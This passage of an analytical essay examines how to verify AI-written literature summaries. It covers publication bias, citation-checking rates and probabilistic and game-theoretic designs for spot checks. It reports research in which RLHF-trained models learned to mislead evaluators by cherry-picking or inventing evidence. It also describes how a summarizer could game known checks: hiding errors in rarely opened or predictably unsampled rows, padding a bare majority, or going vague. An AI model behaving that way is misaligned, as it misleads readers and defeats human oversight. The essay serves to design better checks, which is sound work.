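In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) compared complete reviews instead of average scores. They collected 280 papers on how food systems become more sustainable. Claude picked the 31 it rated most relevant, and two researchers agreed on their own 31. Only six papers were on both lists. Claude then wrote a 1,500-word review from each list, using the same prompt.

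The review of the studies Claude selected followed the field's dominant theory and was politically neutral. The review of the studies the researchers selected was critical of that theory and emphasized power, inequality and the legacy of colonialism. The first review recommended future research on power and on the Global South, but the second showed that researchers had already explored these subjects in depth. The second review, however, listed criticisms of the dominant theory without explaining the theory.

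This is only one comparison on one topic. Lahlou and colleagues judged the reviews themselves, knowing which was which, and some of the difference may be ordinary variation between two runs of the same model. Still, the result fits the citation studies.

A review can also omit papers after they have been selected. The review based on the researchers' list left out 11 of the 31 papers that Claude had received. One researcher spent eight hours finding the gaps and adding the missing material. If the list exists beforehand, software can detect such omissions without sampling by comparing the list with the finished review's references.

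### Whether any pool is neutral

Drawing from an independent pool assumes that the pool is fair, but there are good reasons to doubt that any pool is. Someone has to choose the search terms, the databases and the rule for what counts as relevant. Lahlou and colleagues list many other influences on an AI system's search, including paywalls, the order of results, how many results the system examines and whether it can read scanned documents. The two researchers who rated all 280 papers for relevance agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.31.

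One paper uses the term "bias of ignorance" for papers that never enter the process, as opposed to those that are considered and rejected. Its lead author knew of a relevant theory called "arenas of development" but did not tell his colleagues, to see whether the search would find it, and it didn't. A checker can test a pool the same way, by listing a few relevant papers before the search and checking whether it finds them. Finding them all would be reassuring, although the papers a checker already knows are probably easier to find than the rest.

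A perfect search of the published literature would still miss studies that nobody published. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a comparison of journal articles about antidepressants with reviews of the same trials by the FDA, the US drug regulator. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of them reached publication. It judged another 36 negative or questionable. Of those, 22 remained unpublished and 11 of the 14 published ones conveyed a positive result. The share of positive trials therefore depends on the pool and on who classifies them:

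| Rule | Positive trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All trials, classified by the FDA | 38 of 74 | 51% |
| Published trials, classified by the FDA | 37 of 51 | 73% |
| Published trials, classified by their articles | 48 of 51 | 94% |

A checker who sampled the published articles would confirm a claim that 94% of trials were positive, no matter how many articles they checked. Leaving out unpublished trials raises the share from 51% to 73%, and favourable reporting raises it to 94%. The problem seems to have lessened. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, which adds newer drugs to the comparison, found that negative trials had become more likely to be published with their results reported transparently, though positive trials still had a large advantage.

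AI search tools inherit this gap. Chauhan (2026) points out in *Dead Science Walking* that they cannot retrieve a negative result that nobody indexed, and that a query phrased around a hypothesis will often resemble the abstracts of papers that support it. Chauhan estimates that an AI research system could roughly double the distortion already in the literature, but the estimate comes from multiplying three assumed factors (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2), so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

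Researchers can get around publication bias by starting from a list of studies that was made before the results existed. *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment* started from grants that the US National Institutes of Health had awarded for trials of psychological treatments for depression. Of the 55 funded trials that began, 13 had led to no publication, and the researchers asked the investigators for the missing data. Adding the unpublished comparisons reduced the average benefit from 0.52 to 0.39 standard deviations. The unpublished results were imprecise, and the list covered only part of the evidence because it left out trials with other funders.

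The best reply to the objection is that a claim about a pool of studies can be checked even if the pool isn't neutral. "Most studies support the treatment" has no definite denominator, but the summarizer can supply one by writing "Most randomized trials in adults that appeared in this registry before 2025 support the treatment." Two checkers who disagree about the treatment can then draw from the same list, count the same way, and find any contrary trials that meet the criteria but were left out.

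A claim that passes is true of the trials the rule covers, but it may be false of trials that the rule excludes or that nobody registered. Two reasonable rules can also give opposite majorities, and sampling can't decide which rule is better, because that depends on the question the reader wants answered. The 74 trials are a better guide than the 51 published ones for a patient deciding whether to take an antidepressant, but the published articles may be the right pool for a historian studying what doctors could have read at the time.

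A summarizer who has already read all 80 studies could choose a rule for including studies, such as a minimum length or a cut-off date, that excludes most of the contrary ones, and then follow it faithfully. Fixing the rule before anyone sees the results prevents this. If it is too late for that, the checker can draw samples under two or three rules that the summarizer did not propose. If a majority appears under only one of these rules, it describes only the studies that rule includes, and the summary should name the rule in the same sentence as the claim.

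## When the errors sit where checks rarely fall

A uniform random draw gives every wrong row the same chance of discovery, wherever it is in the list. Most people who check a summary don't draw at random, though, and a summarizer may end up accurate mainly where they look. The argument runs as follows:

1. Checkers open some sources much less often than others.
2. Summarizers gain when their conclusions survive checking.
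3. Errors therefore collect in the sources that checkers rarely open, whether or not the summarizer intends it.

The evidence for the first premise is good. The second holds for some checkers and not others, and the conclusion needs a further assumption.

### Which references readers open

In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) recorded how readers of the English Wikipedia used its references over four weeks in 2019. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views, and 93% of the 24 million cited web addresses received no clicks. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on Wikipedia's readers, reports a total of over 14 million clicks in a month, so the addresses that were clicked received roughly eight clicks each on average.

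Readers favoured references near the top of the page and, to a lesser extent, the bottom. On science and technology pages, they clicked more on references containing words such as "free" and "pdf", and less on those that mentioned JSTOR, a subscription library. But these preferences are weak. When Piccardi and colleagues tried to predict clicks from the wording of a reference and the sentence citing it, their model ranked a clicked reference above an unclicked one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the clicks probably weren't checks. Readers clicked references more often in short, low-quality articles, which suggests they wanted information the article lacked.

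People rarely open the sources of AI-written answers. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on the sources in Google's AI summaries in just 1% of visits, according to PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*. People seem to open sources more often when asked to judge an answer, but not by much. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, but hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time.

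People may also be more likely to check what they already doubt. In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants asked a chatbot questions and rated their trust in each answer. They hovered over a citation, which displayed its web address, for about 10% of the answers that had one (193 of 1,976), and 114 of the 197 participants never did so. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues infer that distrust prompts checking, although seeing the address could also have reduced trust. If they are right, people are less likely to check an error that sounds plausible than one that sounds odd.

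In a pilot study for *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a project to verify AI-written research reports, annotators concentrated well on the first several claims but did worse as the work went on. Reviewers may therefore check late claims in a long report less well, even if the plan covers every claim.

A low rate of opening references matters less for a page with many readers. If readers open a reference in 0.29% of page views, that is still about 29 views for a Wikipedia article with 10,000. A report that an AI tool writes on request may have only one reader.

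### What raters reward

Language models are checked during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that would get high ratings. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied RLHF to an early model that searched the web and cited what it found. Raters compared two answers at a time and judged whether the references supported them, without having to do their own research. For most of the project, raters had to annotate the answers claim by claim in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, they just had to give an overall rating, which was also the only rating used in training.

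Nakano and colleagues warned that this procedure gives models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw an early sign of this in the model's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, but did not measure how much the training contributed to it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, the model wrote short programs, and each counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, which averaged 34 per program. Human evaluators tended to try only two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated this by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, evaluators approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, but the share of correct programs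 barely rose. Evaluators also accepted 18.3 percentage points more of the wrong programs. The trained model made fewer of the errors that people usually check for, and some of its programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed others.

This result roughly fits the argument. The reward covered the easy tests, and the remaining errors were in the tests it left out, although nobody had meant to build a misleading model. In a second task, evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after the model's training, partly because it had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. Both models were small even for 2024, and neither task involved summarizing many sources, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

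More recent studies of what raters prefer have had different results. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' votes between answers from AI systems with web search. Citations that supported a claim raised an answer's score by about as much as irrelevant ones did (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27), and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. But *SciArena* (2025), which collects researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions, found a clear preference for relevant, correctly attributed citations.

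*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. The researchers who voted could open the cited sources, and they slightly preferred answers with fewer citations spread over more sources. In a smaller dataset of 169 votes, raters penalized answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list, but a rater can notice such a mismatch without opening a source.

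Hou and colleagues also had four language models judge the same answers without access to the sources. All four favoured a wider spread of citations more strongly than the researchers did. A typical increase in the spread raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points when the models judged, compared with 1.8 points when the researchers did. Developers often use such models in place of human raters.

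These three studies measure preferences, not what a model learns from them. They suggest that the second premise depends on whose preferences the developer collects. Training on votes like those in Search Arena would reward a model almost as much for an irrelevant citation as for a supporting one. Votes from researchers who can open the sources would reward accuracy more.

### How errors collect without intent

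Errors can become concentrated in rarely checked papers even if the summarizer corrects every error that checkers report. Suppose a source table has 8 wrong rows. Four are for papers that each checker has a 50% chance of opening, and four are for papers that each checker has a 5% chance of opening. After three checkers, an average of 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5 wrong rows remain in the first group and 4 × 0.95³ ≈ 3.4 in the second.

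The table now has fewer than half as many errors as before, but 87% of the remaining errors are in the rows for rarely opened papers. A fourth checker with the same habits would therefore underestimate the error rate, finding errors in about 4% of the rows they checked when about 10% of all rows are wrong.

Training a model differs from correcting individual rows because it changes the model's general behavior. A model that learns to read each paper carefully before describing it will probably do so for rarely checked papers too. The conclusion therefore needs a third premise, that the summarizer's accuracy can vary with something that also affects how often people check, such as a paper's position in the list.

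Paywalls meet this condition even without any reward, so errors could collect behind them even if the second premise were false. A summarizer that can't open a paper has to rely on the abstract or a search snippet, and a reader who can't open the paper either won't notice any resulting mistake.

The most direct test would compare error rates for often-checked and rarely-checked sources in the same summaries, but little evidence of this kind seems to exist. A checker can do this on a small scale by randomly drawing ten papers that are free to read and ten that are not. If 10% of the first group and 40% of the second are misreported, the checker has a 65% chance of finding at least one error in the first group and a 99% chance in the second. Ten papers from each group are too few to measure the difference reliably, but pooling several summaries would help.

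### How many errors it takes to overturn a claim

To overturn a claim based on a count, errors have to be spread across rows. Overturning a majority of 32 to 8, for example, takes 12 wrong rows. Even if a checker has only a 5% chance of opening each of those 12 papers, the chance of opening at least one is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. A single wrong row with the same 5% chance of being checked would be missed 95% of the time.

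A weighted claim can depend on a single row. Meta-analyses usually give more weight to more precise results, so large trials count for more than small ones. Suppose one large trial carries 30% of the weight, the other 31 supporting trials carry 35% between them, and the 8 contrary trials carry the remaining 35%. The summarizer can then say that trials with 65% of the weight support the treatment. If the large trial actually found no benefit, correcting its row lowers that share to 35% and reverses the conclusion.

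A checker who picks five of the 40 papers uniformly at random has a 12.5% chance of including the large trial. If the checker instead draws papers in proportion to their weight, putting each one back before the next draw, the chance of including it in five draws is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. A 95% chance of including the trial requires nine weighted draws, compared with 38 uniform ones.

Weighted draws also work if the errors are spread out. Wrong rows must carry at least 15% of the total weight to reduce support from 65% to 50%, so each weighted draw has at least a 15% chance of landing on one, whether that weight belongs to one large trial or to 14 small ones. Nineteen draws without an error therefore confirm the weighted majority at a 5% risk limit. If the smaller trials on each side had equal weights, the checker would read only about 12 different papers, because the large trial would come up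 repeatedly.

Auditors do the same thing in monetary-unit sampling. They treat a set of invoices as a pile of single dollars, draw dollars at random, and examine the invoice each belongs to. A $10,000 invoice is therefore 100 times as likely to be drawn as a $100 one. The method is good at catching inflated amounts, because inflating an invoice makes it more likely to be drawn. It is bad at catching understated amounts, because an invoice recorded at a tenth of its true value has only a tenth of the chance it would have if recorded correctly.

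Summaries have the same weakness. If the source table gives a large contrary trial too little weight, weighted draws will seldom select it. Participant counts from a trial registry are therefore safer to use than those in the summarizer's table.

### Dividing a few checks among unequal sources

Weighted draws are a good general rule but not always the best defence against a summarizer who knows the odds. Suppose a summary has eight sources, and the harm of an error is measured by how far it shifts the conclusion. An error in reporting the first source would do 10 units of harm, an error in either of the next two would do 5, and an error in any of the other five would do 2. The checker has time to check two sources. The summarizer knows how likely the checker is to open each source, but not which two it will be, because the checker draws them after the summary is final.

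If an undetected error about a source would cause harm h, and the checker opens that source with probability p, the expected harm from an error there is h × (1 − p). A summarizer trying to exploit the checks would choose the source where this value is highest, so the checker should choose the probabilities that make the highest value as low as possible.

Uniform sampling gives each source a probability of 2/8, and an error in the first source then has an expected harm of 10 × 0.75 = 7.5. The checker can do better by moving probability from sources where an error would do little harm to those where it would do more. This keeps helping until the expected harm is equal for every source that the checker might open. If v is that common value, each of these sources needs a probability of

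p = 1 − v/h

and the probabilities must add up to the number of checks. With the three most harmful sources, this means (1 − v/10) + (1 − v/5) + (1 − v/5) = 2, so v = 2. The first source gets a probability of 0.8 and the next two get 0.6 each. The other five get zero, because an error in one of them does only 2 units of harm even if it always escapes.

To apply this, the checker randomly skips one of the three most harmful sources and opens the other two. The checker skips the first with probability 0.2 and each of the others with probability 0.4.

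| Rule for two checks | Chance of opening the source with harm 10 | Each source with harm 5 | Each source with harm 2 | Worst expected harm from one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 25% | 7.5 |
| Always the first two | 100% | 100% and 0% | 0% | 5 |
| In proportion to harm | 67% | 33% | 13% | 3.3 |
| Equalized | 80% | 60% | 0% | 2 |

The equalized rule is best only if the summarizer gets just one source wrong. If all five of the least harmful sources are wrong, together they do 10 units of harm, and the checker never opens any of them. Drawing in proportion to harm guards against this because it gives the checker a 67% chance of opening one of the five, provided no draw includes two of them. If one error is enough to reject the summary, the expected harm from all five under proportional drawing is also 3.3.

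A checker with only a few checks should therefore divide them according to how many errors would change the conclusion. If one or two sources could reverse it, most of the checks should go to those sources. For the 32 of 40, an error does the same harm in any row marked "supports", so equalizing the harm means drawing uniformly from those 32 rows.

### Papers that nobody can open

No way of allocating checks helps with a paper that the checker cannot open. If all 12 wrong rows describe such papers, and the checker substitutes a more accessible paper whenever one is drawn, the check has zero power, as it does for a reader who opens only free papers.

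The remedy is to keep the original draw and record any unavailable paper as unverified. A random sample of eight rows includes at least one of the 12 about 96% of the time. The checker still doesn't learn that the row is wrong, but can no longer report a clean sample. Reporting that "six rows match, none are wrong and two are unverified" also lets readers distinguish a proven error from an unavailable paper.

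In a test of the majority, an unverified row marked "supports" still counts as contrary. Software can first try to open all 40 papers, so that the checker knows how many are out of reach. If five rows marked "supports" can't be verified, support might be as low as 27 of 40 even if every other row is correct. Seven more errors would then be enough to overturn the majority, and the checker needs nine clean papers from the 27 supporting ones that are available. Other cases work the same way:

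| Unverifiable rows marked "supports" | Clean papers needed from the rest marked "supports" (5% risk limit) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 11 | 20 |
| 12 or more | No number is enough |

A few missing papers therefore make little difference, but a dozen make it impossible to confirm the majority. Few of the missing papers are likely to be made up. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that 1% to 2% of the citations in AI systems' answers were hallucinated. At that rate, a list of 40 citations would contain fewer than one hallucination on average.

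Counting papers the checker can't obtain against the claim could lead summarizers to cite only free ones, which would add a new bias if free and subscription papers tend to reach different conclusions. To limit this, the checker can request the paper from a library or let the summarizer supply a copy before counting a row as unverified.

### Choosing claims by importance and risk

Huang and colleagues used a more elaborate sampling scheme in DeepFact. Their reports could contain hundreds of claims, some of which took hours to verify, so experts checked about 40 per report. The scheme first grades each claim's importance from 5 (the report's main argument depends on it) to 1 (irrelevant or off-topic), then sets a quota for each grade. In their example, 40% of the sample comes from grade 5, 35% from grade 4, 20% from grade 3, 5% from grade 2 and none from grade 1.

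Within each grade, the scheme is more likely to sample claims that look risky. An AI evaluator built on GPT-4.1 first labels every claim as supported or not. Claims labelled "supported" have a sampling weight of 1, and all others have a higher weight.

How well this works depends on whether the evaluator flags the right claims. Suppose a grade contains 100 claims, of which 10 are wrong. The evaluator flags 20 claims, each flagged claim gets a weight of 5, and the checker makes ten draws with replacement:

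| Sampling rule | Power if all 10 wrong claims are flagged | Power if none are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten uniform draws | 65% | 65% |
| Ten risk-weighted draws | 96% | 44% |
| Five of each | 88% | 56% |

If a summarizer can predict the evaluator's labels, or if training has rewarded it for claims that similar evaluators accept, its remaining errors will tend to be in claims the evaluator does not flag. Risk weighting then has less power than uniform sampling, though it keeps some because every claim in the grade has a weight of at least 1. Drawing half of the sample uniformly limits the loss of power when the evaluator is wrong, but gives up some power when it is right.

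DeepFact did not test this case. Its reports came from existing research tools by OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, which could not adapt to the sampling scheme. Even without an adversary, the evaluator makes many mistakes. On DeepFact's test claims, a system of the same type agreed with the final labels only 68.8% of the time.

A checker who reaches the right claim may still miss the error in it. Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers, 120 of them with planted errors, among the claims that experts checked. The experts, PhD students working in their own fields, correctly judged 60.8% of the 143, which means they caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing AI verifiers' verdicts and reasoning.

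The error rate in a sample chosen for risk also can't be taken as the overall error rate. Excluding planted errors, 27% of the DeepFact test claims were unsupported, but the sampling deliberately favoured claims that looked wrong. Estimating the rate for whole reports would require reweighting the sample, as in the correction for one-sided searches.

Importance scores have a different weakness when a claim rests on a count. "Most studies support the treatment" would probably get a 5, since a report's main argument may depend on it. Each of the 40 rows behind it might get only a 2 or a 3, because removing any one row would barely change the argument. A scheme that grades claims one at a time would therefore assign few checks to the rows, even though 12 wrong rows would make the main claim false. The checker can avoid this by reserving some checks for the source table and drawing rows from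 it uniformly at random.

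## What random checks guarantee against a summarizer that knows the rules

Drawing rows at random stops a summarizer from hiding errors where nobody looks. But the summarizer may know how many rows the checker will open and what counts as a failure, and can write the summary with those rules in mind. The check's guarantee then depends mostly on what the summarizer loses by failing. The hardest case for the reader is a summarizer that loses only the reader's agreement.

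### A false claim that costs nothing to try

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) analyses this case. A speaker wants a listener to accept a claim, whether or not it is true. The truth depends on several facts, called aspects. The speaker knows them all, but the listener can check only one. For example, a job applicant describes his work in two earlier jobs to an employer who has time to call only one of the previous employers. The listener commits to a rule for what to check and when to accept, and wants the rule that minimises the probability of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. A speaker with a false claim will always try to get it accepted, because a failed lie carries no penalty.

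Their central result, the L-principle, limits how well any such rule can work. Suppose a claim is true only if trials A and B both found a benefit, and the reader can open one of them. Compare three situations: both trials found a benefit, only A did, or only B did. Whatever a summarizer would say in the first situation, a summarizer in either of the others can say too. The reader then has these options:

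- Rejecting the claim is a mistake if both trials found a benefit.
- Accepting it without looking is a mistake if only one did.
- Opening A and accepting if it found a benefit is a mistake if only A did.
- Opening B and accepting if it found a benefit is a mistake if only B did.

Every option leads to a mistake in at least one of the three situations, so even if the reader chooses among the options at random, the probabilities of a mistake in the three situations still add up to at least 1. Tossing a coin to decide which trial to open gives probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1/2, while always opening A gives 0, 1 and 0.

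Randomness can lower the total when the claim concerns a majority. Suppose there are three trials, each equally likely to have found a benefit or not, and all eight combinations of results are equally likely. The summarizer claims that most found a benefit and names two that supposedly did. The reader opens one of the two at random and accepts the claim if that trial found a benefit.

A true claim always passes this check. If no trial found a benefit, the claim always fails. If exactly one did, the summarizer names that trial and one other, and the reader opens the favourable one half the time and wrongly accepts the claim. Three of the eight combinations have exactly one favourable trial, so the probability of a mistake is 3/8 × 1/2, or 3/16. The best rule without randomness accepts the claim if the summarizer can show that trial 1 or trial 2 found a benefit. It is wrong in the two combinations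 where trial 1 or trial 2 is the only favourable one, so its probability of a mistake is 2/8, or 1/4.

No rule with one check can do better than 3/16. The L-principle applies to three groups, each made up of a combination with exactly two favourable trials and the two combinations that have only one of those trials. Each combination with a single favourable trial appears in two of these groups, so giving each of these three combinations a probability of 1/2 satisfies all the constraints with the smallest total probability.

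### One study short of a majority

Glazer and Rubinstein consider only three aspects, but the arithmetic is similar for 40 studies. A majority is 21, so the summarizer names 21 studies as supporting the treatment, and the reader opens one of them at random. If only 20 studies support it, the summarizer names those 20 and one other. The reader has a 1 in 21 chance of opening that other study, so the false claim of a majority passes with probability 20/21, or about 95%.

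One check is of little use. If each of the 40 studies were independently as likely as not to support the treatment, this rule would give the wrong verdict 48% of the time, while a reader who rejected every majority claim without opening any studies would be wrong 44% of the time. With five checks, the rule is wrong 25% of the time, but 76% of the time it still passes a claim that is one study short of a majority.

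Using the single check more cleverly would not help. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) studies a seller who describes a product to a buyer who can inspect one feature. It proves that a seller with j − 1 good features must make a sale at least (j − 1)/j times as often, on average, as one with j. The seller with one fewer can copy what the other would say, and the buyer can tell them apart only by inspecting the missing feature. So if a claim supported by 21 studies, a true majority, always passes, a claim supported by only 20 must pass, on average, at least 20 times in 21.

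A few checks can reveal more if the reader requires more than a bare majority. If the reader accepts only claims that name 32 supporting studies, a summarizer with only 20 has to invent the other 12. Six random checks among the 32 would miss all 12 only about 4% of the time, which is the comparison check described earlier. The drawback is that a summarizer with an honest count of 25 can't meet the requirement, even though "most" would be true. Under any rule, confirming a narrow majority requires reading nearly all the studies.

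### Why the draw must come after the report

These results assume that the summarizer reports before learning which source the reader will open. In the three-trial example, announcing the choice beforehand would raise the reader's error rate from 3/16 to 1/4. The summarizer's claim would then add nothing, because a summarizer could make it and pass whenever that one trial was favourable.

An early draw is even worse with a source table, because the summarizer can report the sampled rows correctly and misreport the others. Knowing only that the sample will come from the first 20 rows helps the summarizer just as much, since the 12 false rows needed to turn 20 supporting studies into 32 all fit in the other 20 rows.

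*Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification* (Silva, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for evidence that isn't fully reliable, such as a worker's sales record. If the worker could see the record before describing his abilities, the employer would learn nothing from the description unless the worker had committed in advance to how he would report.

The summarizer must be unable to predict which rows will be checked, even if they are drawn after the summary is written. A checking program that starts its random number generator from the same seed each time will draw the same row numbers from every 40-row table. A summarizer who has seen a few of these checks could work out which rows get checked, and a model trained against them might learn to be careful only with those rows.

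### When the summarizer suggests what to check

Summaries often point readers to particular sources, with phrases such as "see especially". Ball and Gao show that pointing can help a seller even when the buyer knows the seller always wants a sale. In the equilibria they study, the seller's message reveals which features are best but not whether they are good. The buyer inspects one of these at random and buys if it is good.

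In one numerical example, a product has four features, and the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. A buyer who inspects one feature at random has a 50% chance of finding it good. If the seller points to the best three and the buyer inspects one of those at random, the chance rises to 60%. It is 70% if the seller points to the best two and 80% if the seller points to the single best.

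A buyer who understands this is no worse off for listening to the seller, because they can always ignore the message and inspect a random feature. But a good feature is weaker evidence of overall quality when the seller chose which one to inspect. Finding a good feature at random implies an average of three good features out of four, while finding one by inspecting the best implies an average of 2.5. Pointing also stops helping the seller when buyers are demanding, which in this example means the price exceeds the value of about 2.3 good features.

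The model assumes that the features are interchangeable and that the seller knows which are best. If 20 of 40 studies support a claim, a summarizer can recommend five of those 20 and be sure that all five pass the check. A reader who opens only recommended papers therefore learns that some studies support the claim, but almost nothing about whether most do.

Still, letting the summarizer choose what gets checked isn't always worse in practice. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested this in a laboratory with 192 participants. A sender saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and made a claim about both to a receiver, who would see only one before accepting or rejecting. The receiver earned a point for accepting when the cards totaled at least 11 or rejecting when they totaled less, and the sender earned a point whenever the receiver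 accepted. In some sessions the receiver chose which card to see, and in others the sender did.

Senders told the truth about fewer than 20% of bad hands. They usually exaggerated the lower card, and when they could choose which card to show, they showed the higher one 96% of the time. Yet receivers decided correctly 76.7% of the time when the sender chose the card and 78.2% when they chose it themselves, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason is that a receiver who always sees the higher card knows it is the higher one and can require a higher value before accepting.

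Receivers who had the choice did not use it very well. Burdea and colleagues calculated how different strategies would have done against the claims that senders actually made:

| Receiver's strategy | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Reject everything | 56.2% |
| Check a random card, ignore the claims, accept 6 or more | 75.2% |
| Check a random card, accept a good claim if that card matches | 79.2% |
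| Check the card with the higher claim, accept a good claim if it matches and is 7 or more | 84.8% |

The random check does worse here than the targeted one. This agrees with Glazer and Rubinstein's theory, in which a listener judging two aspects doesn't need to check at random when the claim is that their average is high. A single high card is strong evidence about the total. In a count of 40 studies, each study contributes the same amount, so no single study is such strong evidence. The experiment is also weak evidence about summarizers with a reputation to protect, because participants played for 50 pence a point with a randomly chosen partner each round.

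### Why "most" is harder to protect than a count

A single random check can reveal everything if the summarizer's reward rises gradually. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) gives the example of a firm that is interviewing a programmer and wants to know his skill at mathematics and at coding, but can test only one. The programmer wants the firm to believe his total skill is as high as possible.

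The firm asks the candidate to choose the probability that he is tested on mathematics rather than coding. This probability should equal mathematics' share of his total skill. Suppose his true scores are 6 in mathematics and 4 in coding. If he honestly chooses 60%, the firm infers a total of 10 from either test. If he chooses 80% instead, the firm infers a total of 7.5 from his mathematics score, or 20 from his coding score, which it takes to be a fifth of his skill. The expected value of the inferred total is 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 20 = 10, the same as if he had chosen honestly.

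The same idea works for a count of studies. Suppose the reader gives one unit of credit for each study that the summarizer marks as supporting the treatment, opens one of those studies at random, and withdraws all the credit if it does not support the treatment. If the summarizer has 20 supporting studies but marks 32, it passes the check with probability 20/32. Its expected credit is 32 × 20/32 = 20, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. If each further study adds less credit than the one before, exaggerating lowers its expected credit.

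"Most studies" breaks this balance because the summarizer gets nothing with 20 supporting studies and the reader's agreement with 21. If it invents one study, it gets the full reward 95% of the time. Carroll and Egorov prove that a single check cannot reveal everything when the components are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. A bare majority is an extreme case, since any one of the 21 studies would be worth nothing alone.

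A reader can therefore weaken the summarizer's incentive to distort by responding to the number of supporting studies instead of a word like "most". If the reader funds a treatment only when "most studies" support it, the summarizer has a strong reason to turn 20 into 21. It has little reason to do so if each supporting study makes the reader only slightly more confident.

Carroll and Egorov assume that the check is always accurate and that the checker commits to carrying it out. Their general version also lets the receiver assume the worst about someone who fails the check, even about facts that nobody checked. They show that gradual rewards still allow full revelation without this last assumption, though each fact's probability of being checked may have to change. For a reader of summaries, accuracy is the more doubtful assumption, because a checker who misreads a paper would deny an honest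 summarizer all credit.

### Avoiding the check by saying less

A summarizer who expects a strict check may respond by making claims that are harder to check. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, argue that cheaper fact-checking can make public messages less informative, because senders then prefer vaguer messages to bold ones, which invite scrutiny. In their model, a sender addresses a large audience whose members can each pay to learn the truth, some more cheaply than others. The sender decides in advance how informative the message will be, and any verifiable statement has to be true.

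This result is less secure than it sounds. If the sender could commit to any message, the paper's payoff formula would make full disclosure the best policy however easy checking became, because the sender does best when the audience knows the truth. When the sender can only show hard evidence or stay silent, Lukyanov and Safaryan call the effect on informativeness ambiguous. Their conclusion therefore depends on a version in which the sender can add an unverifiable label, and they only sketch the proof for that version. They also cite work by Matysková and Montes that suggests the opposite for a single receiver, because the sender may reveal more to discourage the receiver from investigating.

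Even so, a summarizer could plausibly evade spot checks by replacing checkable claims, such as "32 of 40 studies support the treatment," with vague ones, such as "the evidence is broadly encouraging." A developer who penalized only wrong table rows would reward a model for leaving out the table.

Silva's results suggest why the table matters when checks are unreliable. If a worker's ability is a single number, and better workers tend to have better sales, asking workers to rate themselves adds nothing to the sales record. A more specific report can help. In one of Silva's examples, a seller states a product's exact quality, and the buyer, whose test is sometimes wrong, buys only if the test result matches. The seller avoids exaggerating because a false statement is less likely to match. A summarizer that fills in 40 specific rows makes 40 statements that could fail to match, so the reader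 should ask for the rows before deciding how many to check.

### Adding a penalty

So far, a failed check has at worst cost the summarizer the credit it was seeking. Suppose now that a misreport gains the summarizer b if nobody notices it, and that the summarizer forgoes this gain and also loses L if the checker catches it. If the chance of a catch is q, the expected gain from misreporting is

(1 − q) × b − q × L

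This is negative, and misreporting doesn't pay, when

q > b/(b + L)

With five random checks of 40 rows, a single misreport has a 5/40, or 12.5%, chance of discovery. The condition then requires L to be more than seven times b. The required penalty falls quickly as the checker reads more or the summarizer needs more false rows:

| False rows and checks | Chance of a catch | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
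|---|---|---|
| 1 of 40 false, 1 check | 2.5% | 39 |
| 1 of 40 false, 5 checks | 12.5% | 7 |
| 1 of 40 false, 10 checks | 25% | 3 |
| 1 of 40 false, 20 checks | 50% | 1 |
| 12 of 40 false, 5 checks | 85.1% | 0.18 |

A summarizer that needs 12 false rows to turn 20 supporting studies into 32 is caught 85% of the time, so a small penalty is enough to deter it from faking a wide majority. The same penalty does little to deter a summarizer that needs only one false row to reach 21.

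The same formula applies to the count with gradual credit. Adding one false study to 20 real ones gains the summarizer one unit of credit and puts 20 at risk. Deterring this requires a chance of discovery above 1/21. Checking one of the 21 studies at random gives a chance of exactly 1/21, so the summarizer breaks even on average.

Mistakes by the checker raise the penalty needed to deter misreporting. If the checker recognizes only 70% of the misreports it opens, the chance of catching one falls from 12.5% to 8.75%, and the penalty has to exceed 10.4 times the gain. False alarms also weaken deterrence because honest summarizers are sometimes penalized too. If a check flags 5% of honest tables and 12.5% of those with one misreport, honesty lowers the chance of a penalty by only 7.5 percentage points, and the penalty has to be nearly 12 times the gain.

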